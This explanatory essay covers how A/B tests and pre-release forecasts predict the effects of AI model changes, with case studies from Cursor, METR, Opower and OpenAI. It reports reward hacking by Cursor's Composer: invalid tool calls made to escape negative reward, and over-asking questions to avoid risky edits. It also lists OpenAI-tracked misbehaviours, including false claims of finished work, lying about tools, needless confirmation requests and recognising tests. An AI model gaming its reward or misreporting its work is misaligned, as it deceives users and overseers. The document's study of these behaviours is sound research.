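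Oh and colleagues, at the advertising company Dable in Seoul, tried a compromise between pooling the two arms' data and keeping it separate. Their models choose an ad and bid for the space to show it, and only winning bids produce training data. A model trains on a record from the other arm only if it would have ranked the same ad highly and would not have bid much less.

They also tried to measure the bias directly in a live test. One model served all the traffic for two days, learned only from its own data, and was then frozen as a reference. After two days of collecting mixed data, they ran the reference alongside four models that had used the mixed data in different ways. The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the reference, 9.73 for the model with pooled data, 10.74 for the one with separate data, and 20.02 for the better of the two filtered models.

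The filter seems to have worked very well, but the final comparison lasted three days and covered one advertiser. The 95% intervals are 13.33 to 32.16 for the reference and 5.95 to 20.08 for pooled data, so much of the gap could be chance. With more data, the same procedure could provide a good ground truth, since it compares each model with one that never learned from the other arm.

### When the worse algorithm wins

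A company that only wants to pick the better algorithm can tolerate an error in the size of the estimated effect, as long as the sign is right. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) works out when the sign is right. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses between options of unknown quality and learns only about the ones it chooses, so it must balance exploration (trying uncertain options) against exploitation (sticking with the option that has done best so far).

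One of their examples is a website that recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings. Suppose company X satisfies 80% of its customers and company Y satisfies 20%. A greedy algorithm tries each company once, then always recommends the one with the higher average rating. There is a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance that X's first customer is unhappy and Y's first customer is happy. X's average is then zero and Y's stays above zero, so the algorithm never recommends X again. Because of such cases, its expected loss grows in proportion to the number of customers. With the right amount of exploration, the expected loss grows only logarithmically.

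The result changes when the two algorithms share their ratings in an A/B test. The exploring algorithm keeps sending some customers to X, so X's average rating recovers, and the greedy algorithm switches to X without having done any of the exploring itself. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's expected loss then stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs, while the other algorithm's loss keeps growing. The greedy algorithm therefore wins the test, although it would do worse if it served every customer.

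Data sharing therefore reverses the sign when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too little. If it is worse because it explores too much, the sign stays the same, because the algorithm wastes recommendations on poor options with or without the other arm's data. Li and colleagues prove this for standard families of bandit algorithms, and applying it to other algorithms is an extrapolation. Their model assumes all users have the same preferences. The more a system personalises its recommendations, the less it can learn from the other arm's users, and the smaller the bias should be.

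They propose a warning sign for companies that release a new version in stages. If the overall average outcome falls as more users get the apparent winner, the test may have picked the wrong algorithm. In one simulation, though, the overall loss rose sharply only when the greedy algorithm had about 96% of users, so a company that stopped checking after a 50:50 stage would have missed the rise.

### Cursor's training loop

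Most developers of language models train on fixed data and release a new checkpoint every few months. Cursor first shortened this cycle for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step.

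In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests, but had fewer bad ones to reject. That is a real improvement, though it might come entirely from knowing when to show nothing.

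*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system at Cursor for Composer, the company's model for longer coding tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, runs offline evaluations to check for regressions, and releases the new checkpoint if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

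The speed matters because this kind of reinforcement learning works best with on-policy data, which comes from the same checkpoint that the developer is updating. Training with real users also avoids an inaccuracy of simulated training, because a company can simulate a programmer's computer much more easily than it can simulate the programmer.

### Two episodes of reward hacking

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. If the reward were 1 for success and −1 for failure, a task with a 30% chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid call would effectively receive 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative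 examples.

In the second episode, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the part of the reward that came from its edits didn't penalise it for code it didn't write. Cursor had intended Tab to earn zero for doing nothing, but this was a loophole in Composer's reward. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in Composer's reward discouraged asking too many. When monitoring showed the editing rate falling, Cursor changed the reward to stabilise it.

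Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live training but also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This doesn't help when the cheating neither annoys users nor shows up in anything the company monitors, as was the case at first with the flattery that users rewarded at OpenAI.

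### What the A/B test at Cursor can show

Cursor A/B tested its improvements to Composer 1.5 in Auto, a setting in which the company chooses the model for the user. It reported three changes:

| Metric | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three figures are improvements, but the post gives no confidence intervals, number of users or duration, and doesn't specify whether the first two are relative changes or percentage points. If dissatisfied follow-ups fell by a relative 3.13% from a rate of 10%, the difference would be statistically significant with about 70,000 users per arm. A popular product could easily reach that number, so chance may not be the biggest problem.

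Latency is an outcome of the test, but it can also affect the other two metrics, since people may be less likely to complain when they get an answer sooner. At the rate seen in Booking.com's delay test, a 10% gain in speed would raise conversion by less than 0.2%, but programmers waiting for a coding model could be much more sensitive to delay. An extra arm that ran the new model with an artificial delay would show how much of the improvement came from better code.

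The first metric can also rise because the model attempts fewer risky edits. Suppose Composer makes 80 easy edits, of which 90% stay in the code, and 20 risky ones, of which 40% stay. That leaves 80 of the 100 edits in the code. If the model replaces half of the risky edits with questions, 76 of 90 edits stay, so the rate rises from 80% to about 84% even though users keep fewer edits. Nothing in the post indicates that this happened in the A/B test, but the second reward-hacking episode is a good reason to report the number of edits along with the share that stay.

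Cursor has since released Composer 2 and 2.5, so these figures describe an older model.

### Frozen checkpoints and continuous training

Nobody has reported symbiosis bias at Cursor. One can only infer that it is possible from how the company trains its models, because the post does not say how Cursor divided the training data between the arms or whether the models kept training during the test.

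If both arms used frozen checkpoints, neither model could learn from the other's users during the test, and the test was a fair comparison of two fixed sets of weights, like Meta's test of AdLlama.

If the new model continued to train, its arm could have gone through as many as 33 checkpoints in a week. The test would then have measured the average effect of a series of models, and a prediction about any one of them would be hard to check. Training on pooled data would also have exposed the new model to the other arm's conversations, which Cursor has reason to avoid because they would not be on-policy.

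The arms therefore seem more likely to train on separate data, but that biases the test in a different way. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy and progress requires large batches. A model that learns from a small test arm might improve more slowly than it would with all of Cursor's users, and the test would then understate the benefit of a full release.

Freezing both models is the simplest solution when the prediction is about two particular checkpoints, but it works less well when the company plans to resume training after launch. In Si's simulation, the estimate from frozen models differed from the full-rollout effect by 1.1 points because it left out what each algorithm would have learned from its own users. Forecasters should therefore state whether they are predicting the effect of fixed weights or of a system that continues to learn.

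### Other links between the arms

Even frozen models can affect each other's users. In a shared market, one arm may gain at the other's expense, as when ads compete for the same viewers. Si cites studies of online marketplaces in which the bias from interference could be as large as the treatment effect. Arms can also interfere by sharing servers. If a new model needs more processing time, users of the old model may have to wait longer too, so the comparison would miss part of the slowdown that a full rollout would cause.

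Social contact is a third route. If a better ranking of posts leads some users to share more, their contacts in the control arm will see more posts too. To measure this effect at LinkedIn, Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms*, divided users into 3,000 clusters of closely connected people. In some clusters they assigned a new ranking algorithm person by person, and in others they gave everyone the same version. Without interference, both methods should give the same estimate on average.

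Two months after the launch in August 2016, person-by-person assignment gave a smaller estimate than cluster assignment (p = 0.048). Before the launch, the two estimates had not differed significantly (p = 0.68). This fits the idea that improvements had spread to the control group, but the evidence is modest because the p-value is only just below 0.05 and the researchers had tested several LinkedIn experiments. The gap between the two estimates probably understates the interference, because only 28% of connections were between people in the same cluster.

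## Whether results hold for other people and later dates, at Opower and METR

The result of an A/B test may not hold for different users, even if the test is free of interference. An experiment's external validity is the extent to which its result holds for other people, settings and dates. External validity is a problem because effects usually differ in size between people, and sometimes in sign. Statisticians call this variation heterogeneity. Some of the best evidence on how large an error it can cause in a prediction comes from Opower, an American company that ran nearly the same experiment 111 times.

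### One letter, 111 trials

Opower produces letters that electricity utilities send to their customers. Each letter compares a household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size, and gives tips on saving energy. A utility can easily leave a random group of households off the mailing list, so nearly every programme was a randomised trial. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) collected the results of 111 trials at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households. On average, the letters cut electricity use by 1.31% in the first year.

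The effect ranged from 0.50% to 2.63%, although the letter was much the same everywhere. The standard deviation between trials was 0.45 percentage points, while the average standard error of a single trial was 0.18 points. Chance error therefore accounts for about a sixth of the variance, and most of the differences between trials were real.

Allcott used detailed records on 508,295 households in the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the other 101. One method assumed that the effect varies linearly with household characteristics. The other gave more weight to the kinds of households that were more common in the later trials.

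| Source of the estimate | Average saving in the 101 later trials |
|---|---|
| First ten trials, no adjustment | about 1.7% |
| First ten trials, reweighted households | 1.67% |
| First ten trials, straight-line adjustment | 1.92% |
| Measured in the later trials | 1.26% |

The two adjusted predictions were too high by 0.41 and 0.66 points, which is between a third and a half of the true effect. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. Predictions based on an earlier experiment with about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb would have been even further off, because its effects were three to six times larger than those in Opower's first ten trials.

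### Why household data did not help

Reweighting made almost no difference, and the linear adjustment made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating saved about 0.98 points more than other homes, and they made up 12% of homes in the early trials and 36% in the later ones. The adjustment therefore raised the prediction by 0.24 × 0.98, or about 0.24 points. The correction was reasonable, but something else lowered the effect by much more. Predictions for individual trials were not positively correlated with the results.

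Early and later sites differed largely in characteristics of the utility or its area. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to join early, and their customers responded more strongly. Many investor-owned utilities waited until the letters had worked elsewhere, and their customers responded less, perhaps because those customers paid less attention to information from the company. Ownership is the same for every household at a utility, so comparing households within a utility can't show how ownership affects the response. For other variables, such comparisons could be misleading. When Allcott compared utilities, effects were larger in areas that voted more Democratic, but the relationship among individual households was often the reverse.

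Utilities also tended to start with the customers who used the most electricity and had the most to save. When a utility extended the programme to another group, the effect was on average 0.09 points smaller than in the previous group.

Allcott calls this site selection bias. It can arise without manipulation, and each trial gave a sound estimate for its own households. Even with data on all 111 trials, the utilities' characteristics explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later trials. A company that first tests a new model on volunteers, or in the country where its product is most popular, selects its early sites in a similar way.

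Choosing sites at random would have worked much better. Effects across the 111 trials had a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so the average of ten drawn at random would typically miss the overall average by about 0.14 points. Randomised trials are still worth using despite the failure, because Allcott found that trials at other utilities predicted a utility's effect better than non-experimental estimates from that utility's own data.

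### Conditional effects and reweighting

A conditional effect is the average effect among users who share some characteristic x, such as their country or level of experience:

τ(x) = mean of Y(B) − Y(A) among users with characteristic x

The average treatment effect in any population is the average of these conditional effects, weighted by each group's share of the population. If the conditional effects are the same in the test and in the market where the company wants to launch, the effect in the market is

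sum over all x of (share of x in the market) × (mean outcome in arm B at x − mean outcome in arm A at x)

Suppose a new coding model raises the share of tasks that novices complete by 10 percentage points, because it explains more, and lowers it by 5 points for experts, because the explanations get in their way. In a test with 80% novices, the average effect is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = +7 points

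In a market with only 20% novices, it is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2 points

These are different estimands, so forecasts of +7 for the test and −2 for the market would both be exactly right.

An analyst can get from +7 to −2 by weighting each user by their group's share of the market divided by its share of the test. Novices get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and experts get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimate then depends mostly on the few experts in the test, which makes it noisier. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, the variance rises by a factor of 0.2²/0.8 + 0.8²/0.2 = 3.25, so a test of 10,000 users is about as precise as a test of 3,100 whose mix of users matches the market.

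Allcott lists four conditions for this calculation. First, among users with the same x, assignment to arms must be unrelated to their potential outcomes. Second, both arms must contain such users. Random assignment satisfies these two conditions. Third, the average effect on users with the same x must be the same in the test as in the market. Fourth, the test must include every kind of user in the market. If the test had no experts, their weight would be 0.8/0, and no calculation could recover the effect on them.

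The third condition is the one that failed at Opower. It would fail for the coding model if the experts in the test were enthusiasts who had volunteered to try new tools. Suppose they lose 5 points but experts in the wider market lose 9. The true effect in the market is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 9 = −5.2 points, but reweighting still gives −2. No one could detect the mistake from the test data, because the enthusiasts and the other experts have the same recorded x.

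The forecast also depends on whether the effect is expressed in percentage points or as a proportion. Suppose a new model raises renewals from 10% to 11% in one country. In another country where 30% of users renew, a gain of 1 point would bring renewals to 31%, while a gain of a tenth would bring them to 33%. Allcott expressed savings as a percentage of electricity use because these percentages varied less between trials than savings in kilowatt-hours did. A developer with enough past A/B tests can choose a scale in the same way.

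### The danger of searching subgroups

One way to look for conditional effects is to split the users in a finished test into many groups. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (Xie, Chen and Shi, 2018) describes cases at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in which this was useful. One test had lowered a metric, and the drop came from the users who viewed the most snaps. That led the engineers to a problem with loading large numbers of snaps, which they could not have found from the average alone.

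But a search can also find differences that don't exist. Xie and colleagues simulated 30 groups with no real effect in any of them and tested each at the usual 5% level. Three groups appeared to have an effect. With 30 independent groups, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A company that tests 200 countries should expect about ten false findings if there is no real effect in any of them. Testing each group against zero also doesn't show whether the groups differ. If the new version helps everyone equally, many groups will show a significant effect, although none differs from the average.

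Snap's toolkit compares each group with the average and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure ranks the p-values of the m groups from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most (k/m) × q. The groups up to that rank count as different from the average. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false findings among those groups is at most q. With 30 groups and q = 0.05, the limit is 0.0017 for the smallest p-value, 0.0033 for the second and 0.005 for the third. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.02, and all the others are well above their limits, only the first two groups pass.

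The procedure limits false findings, but a test still needs enough users to detect differences between groups. If the users are split into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups' effects is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many users as detecting the overall effect itself. A forecaster who names one group in advance doesn't have to correct for searching through 30, but still needs the larger sample.

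### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which both the forecasts and the choice of participants mattered. Becker, Rush and colleagues describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI tools on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

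The trial randomised tasks, so each developer worked both with and without AI. This removes much of the noise from comparing fast developers with slow ones, which makes a trial with only 16 people worthwhile. But the two conditions can interfere with each other if a developer learns something from AI on one task and uses it on the next task without AI.

The researchers collected forecasts from the developers and from outside experts:

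| | Change in time to complete a task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers expected a task that would take 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it, but the trial's estimate was 119. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but all the forecasts predicted a speedup. After finishing the work, the developers still believed AI had saved them time, so asking users whether a tool helps them is a poor substitute for measuring its effect.

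But the trial provides only one result to check forecasts against, no matter how many people made them. It also doesn't show that AI slowed down developers in general. The 16 developers in the trial knew their projects extremely well, and those projects were large and had high standards. A novice working on unfamiliar code might have gained a lot from the same tools, and reweighting the experts' results couldn't show how much.

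### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Among developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both point estimates were reductions in task time, whereas the early-2025 estimate was an increase, but both new intervals included zero.

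METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because more developers were unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so it was hard to tell how much time they had spent on each task.

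Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI would save 60 minutes on five of them and 5 minutes on the other five, an average of 32.5 minutes. If the developer holds back from the trial three of the tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining seven is (2 × 60 + 5 × 5)/7, or about 21 minutes. The trial would estimate this smaller saving correctly, because it assigned those seven tasks at random. But the result would make AI look less useful than it is across all ten tasks, whereas selection at Opower made the letters look too effective for later customers.

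METR concluded that it needed a different design. The options it considered included shorter, more intensive experiments and data from developers' ordinary work. Higher pay might persuade more people to accept tasks without AI. Data from ordinary work would include people who refuse to give up AI, but it lacks random assignment, so it has the same problem as the job-training data LaLonde examined.

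Both trials estimate how allowing AI changes the time a task takes. That makes them useful ground truth for forecasts about AI and productivity, but not for forecasts about a training change, because neither trial randomly assigned developers to differently trained models. The difference between the two trials' results doesn't show the effect of better training either, because several things changed between early 2025 and the second trial. The models and the tools around them improved, developers had more practice, and the mix of people and tasks was different.

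METR could test a training change by allowing AI on every task and randomly assigning one of two models, with the same editor and settings. This would reduce the selection problem, since developers would no longer risk having to work without AI. But the difference between two good models would probably be much smaller than the difference between AI and no AI, so the trial would need far more than 246 tasks.

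### Answers in users' own accounts

The setting can also change a model's behaviour, because a chatbot may draw on a user's earlier conversations or search history, which offline evaluations normally leave out. To measure this difference, Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States for *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (2025). The participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user history.

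For all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, the answers varied more between users' accounts than between offline runs. When asked to recommend companies, the model named Tesla 93% of the time offline and 35% of the time in users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. On one multiple-choice question about medicine, the model gave all four possible answers across users' accounts, including some it never gave offline.

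The researchers then simulated users by adding a stored conversation or a personal profile to the prompt, and had ten simulated users ask 514 benchmark questions. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with stored conversations gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten offline runs. Some of those answers would probably have appeared in another ten offline runs, so personalisation does not account for the whole 23%. Gemini's scores with simulated users were consistently below all of its offline scores, which is clearer evidence that personalisation had an effect.

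This is good evidence that offline answers can be unrepresentative, but the numbers apply to a small set of prompts. The researchers chose the four benchmark questions because their answers already varied offline, so easier questions would show less difference. The chat products may also have given the models different instructions from the offline runs, so personalisation may not be the only cause.

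Wang, Ho and Koyejo note that the variation between simulated users was about as large as the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, and argue that it could reorder the ranking. The ranking would change only if personalisation affects the models differently. If it lowers every model's score by 2 points, the order stays the same, and so does the predicted difference between an old checkpoint and a new one. If the new checkpoint uses a person's history much better than the old one, an offline test without any history won't measure the improvement, but an A/B test will, because people in both arms use their own accounts.

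### Early users and later users

The mix of users in an A/B test also changes while it runs. In most online tests, people enter when they first use the feature. Daily users enter almost immediately and occasional users later, so heavy users make up too large a share of a short test.

*Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (Wang, Huang and Han, 2025) describes a nine-day test with 333,870 participants on WeChat, a Chinese social media platform. The test evaluated a new search algorithm that gave priority to content users had looked at in the previous week. For the first four days, the algorithm seemed to raise the click-through rate significantly, but from the fifth day on, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that the algorithm worked better for active users because it had more of their recent activity to draw on.

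A changing mix of users can produce such a pattern even if the effect on each user stays the same. Suppose 20% of users search every day and gain 1 point from the new algorithm, and the other 80% have a 10% chance of searching on any given day and lose 0.25 points. The average effect on all users is zero. But after the first day, 71% of the people in the test are daily users, and the estimated effect is 0.64 points. After nine days, daily users are 29% of the test, and the estimate has fallen to 0.11 points.

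Wang, Huang and Han estimate how likely each kind of user is to have entered the test by a given day, and give more weight to the kinds that are still under-represented. They use the same reweighting formula, but with weights that change daily. Their system also warns experimenters not to stop while some kinds of users are still largely missing. In the search test, the adjusted estimate reached the right answer two days earlier than the unadjusted one. Across 600 WeChat experiments, the system raised the detection rate for effective changes by 28–37% and reduced the false positive rate by 17–29%.

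### Novelty and learning

An effect can also change because the same people react differently over time. Some users click on a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest (a novelty effect). Others do worse at first because they are used to the old version, and improve with practice. Learning seems likely to matter for AI products, because people have to learn which tasks a model can do and how to ask for them. In METR's first trial, the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI, although one person is very weak evidence.

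An estimate can fall because novelty is wearing off or because occasional users are arriving, and the fall alone doesn't show which. The WeChat researchers thought learning was unlikely in their case because users would barely notice the change in the ranking. For a more visible change, an experimenter can randomly assign users to three groups. One group gets the new model immediately, another gets it after a month, and the last keeps the old one. In the second month, the first two groups both have the new model, so any difference between them comes from the first group's extra month of use.

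Suppose that at the start of the second month, people complete 30% of their tasks with the old model, 33% if they have just received the new one, and 31% if they have had it for a month. The new model's initial gain is then 3 points, of which 2 are a novelty effect. If the chatbot remembers its users, people who have had the new model for a month have also given it more of their history, so this comparison measures the combined effect of that history and of people getting used to the model.

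### How quickly results age

A test long enough to measure learning may end after many users have moved to another model. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from applications to AI models. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI models had a half-life of six weeks in Vercel data from November 2026, and that most of the traffic went to models less than two months old.

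If a half-life of six weeks means that a model's traffic halves every six weeks, a model would keep about 35% of its original traffic after nine weeks, the length of Netflix's 63-day tests, and about 5% after six months. These figures describe developers who can switch models easily, but people who use a chatbot's default model switch only when the company changes the default. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that its traffic also shifted toward open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their share rose from 11% of volume in April to 29% in June.

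An A/B result becomes a poorer guide to new decisions over time because the next model will be compared with a better model and its users will have different habits. Suppose a training method raised task completion by 4 percentage points when the base model completed 60% of tasks. If the next base model completes 90% without the method, it already completes many of the tasks that used to require the method, so the gain may be much smaller even if the method works as before.

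A forecast therefore needs a date and a population as well as a number. "This change adds 2 points" could be right in one month and wrong in another, but "this change will add 2 points among paying American users in January" can be scored in January. A company can also keep a small random group on the old model after the launch, and continue the comparison for as long as it is willing to run both models.

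## OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4, checked after release

In March 2026, OpenAI registered forecasts of how often its new model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would misbehave in ChatGPT, and later checked them against real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method, deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The forecasts distinguished common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour well. But on the main registered test, they did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking.

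### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Many safety tests use prompts that someone wrote or selected to provoke bad behaviour. They show what a model can do at its worst, but not how often it will do so in ordinary use. Deployment simulation starts from ordinary use instead:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message. This part is the prefix.
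2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before, and add any to the list.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, have another model grade the replies, and freeze the share it flags as the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real replies from the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

If the grader flags 25 of 100,000 simulated replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, grades both the simulated and the real replies, so its mistakes can affect both rates in the same way. The check therefore measures how well the method predicts what the grader will flag, which may differ from what a person would call misbehaviour.

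The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

Ordinary conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell real use from tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests as tests.

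### Twenty behaviours and two baselines

Eleven of the 20 tracked behaviours are kinds of content that OpenAI doesn't allow. The other nine mostly involve deceiving the user. In calculator hacking, for example, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
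|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Other sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
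| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Claims of real-world experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| False claims to have finished the work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| False claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
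| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The GPT-5.4 measurements come from about 700,000 conversations between 12 and 26 March 2026. The researchers had fixed this window in advance as 7 to 21 days after release.

They compared the forecasts with two baselines. The no-change baseline predicts that GPT-5.4 will have the same rates as GPT-5.2. The other baseline uses Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers nine of the disallowed kinds of content. To turn its results into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of content using three earlier models:

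log(rate in ChatGPT) = α × log(failure rate on the test) + β

Three points are very few for fitting a line with two unknowns. GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt about non-violent crime, so the line predicted only 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 11.4.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

For rare events, the size of an error as a proportion matters more than its absolute size. An error of 10 per 100,000 is trivial for fabricated facts but would triple the rate of extremism. Williams and colleagues therefore describe most errors as a factor, the larger rate divided by the smaller. For the registered tests they used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were true:

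score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

Here N is the number of replies, K is the number the grader flagged, and p is the forecast rate. Lower scores are better. Suppose the grader flags 20 of 100,000 replies. A forecast of 20 per 100,000 scores 190.3, a forecast of 10 scores 194.2, and a forecast of 40 scores 196.5. On average, forecasters get the best score by stating the rate they expect.

A forecast of exactly zero would get an infinitely bad score if the behaviour occurred even once. To avoid this, the researchers calculate the rate for K occurrences in N replies as (K + ½)/(N + 1), so no occurrences in 200,000 replies gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

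The final step averages the scores across behaviours, which gives common behaviours more weight. The penalty for being wrong by a factor of two is ten times as large for a behaviour that occurs in 200 of 100,000 replies as for one that occurs in 20.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Deployment simulation's best result was in predicting whether the rate of a disallowed kind of content would rise or fall. Across the GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases, such a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts misses were for extremism, where every model had a perfect test score, so the test could not predict any change. Across changes of all sizes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

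Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right. The researchers ran the simulations for the other nine after the models had been released. For the nine kinds of content in GPT-5.4 that both methods cover, each predicted seven directions correctly.

The forecast rates were less accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

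Deployment simulation scored better than the no-change baseline on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. To test whether it was really better, the researchers flipped the signs of the 20 score differences in all of the roughly one million possible combinations. In 66% of them, the simulation's average score relative to the baseline was at least as good as in the real data (p = 0.66), so the test gives no evidence that the simulation was better.

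Three behaviours largely decided this result. The simulation lost 100 points per 100,000 replies on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking, and gained 97 on lying about tools. The other 17 behaviours together added a loss of only about 5 points. So the test is also only weak evidence that the method has no skill.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better against the no-change baseline where rates changed a lot. It had a smaller error than the baseline for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. This is partly guaranteed, because the baseline's error is large when a behaviour changes a lot and small when it hardly changes. Nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change a lot.

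### A high correlation with little skill at predicting change

The forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a release. A correlation this high is compatible with the method's failure to beat the no-change baseline.

GPT-5.4's measured rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000, but a typical rate changed by a factor of only about 1.5 between the two models. Any forecast that treats fabricated facts as common and extremism as rare will therefore correlate highly with the outcomes. For the 20 behaviours in the table, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the baseline that assumes no change. The simulation's high correlation doesn't show that it can predict which behaviours will become more common.

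A better check of skill is the correlation between the forecast and measured changes from GPT-5.2. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 0.40. It rises to 0.73 without calculator hacking, so the simulation probably contained useful information about the other behaviours. But calculator hacking was the worst miss, and excluding it after seeing the result favours the method. Both changes are also calculated from the same GPT-5.2 measurement, so any chance error in that measurement makes them look more alike.

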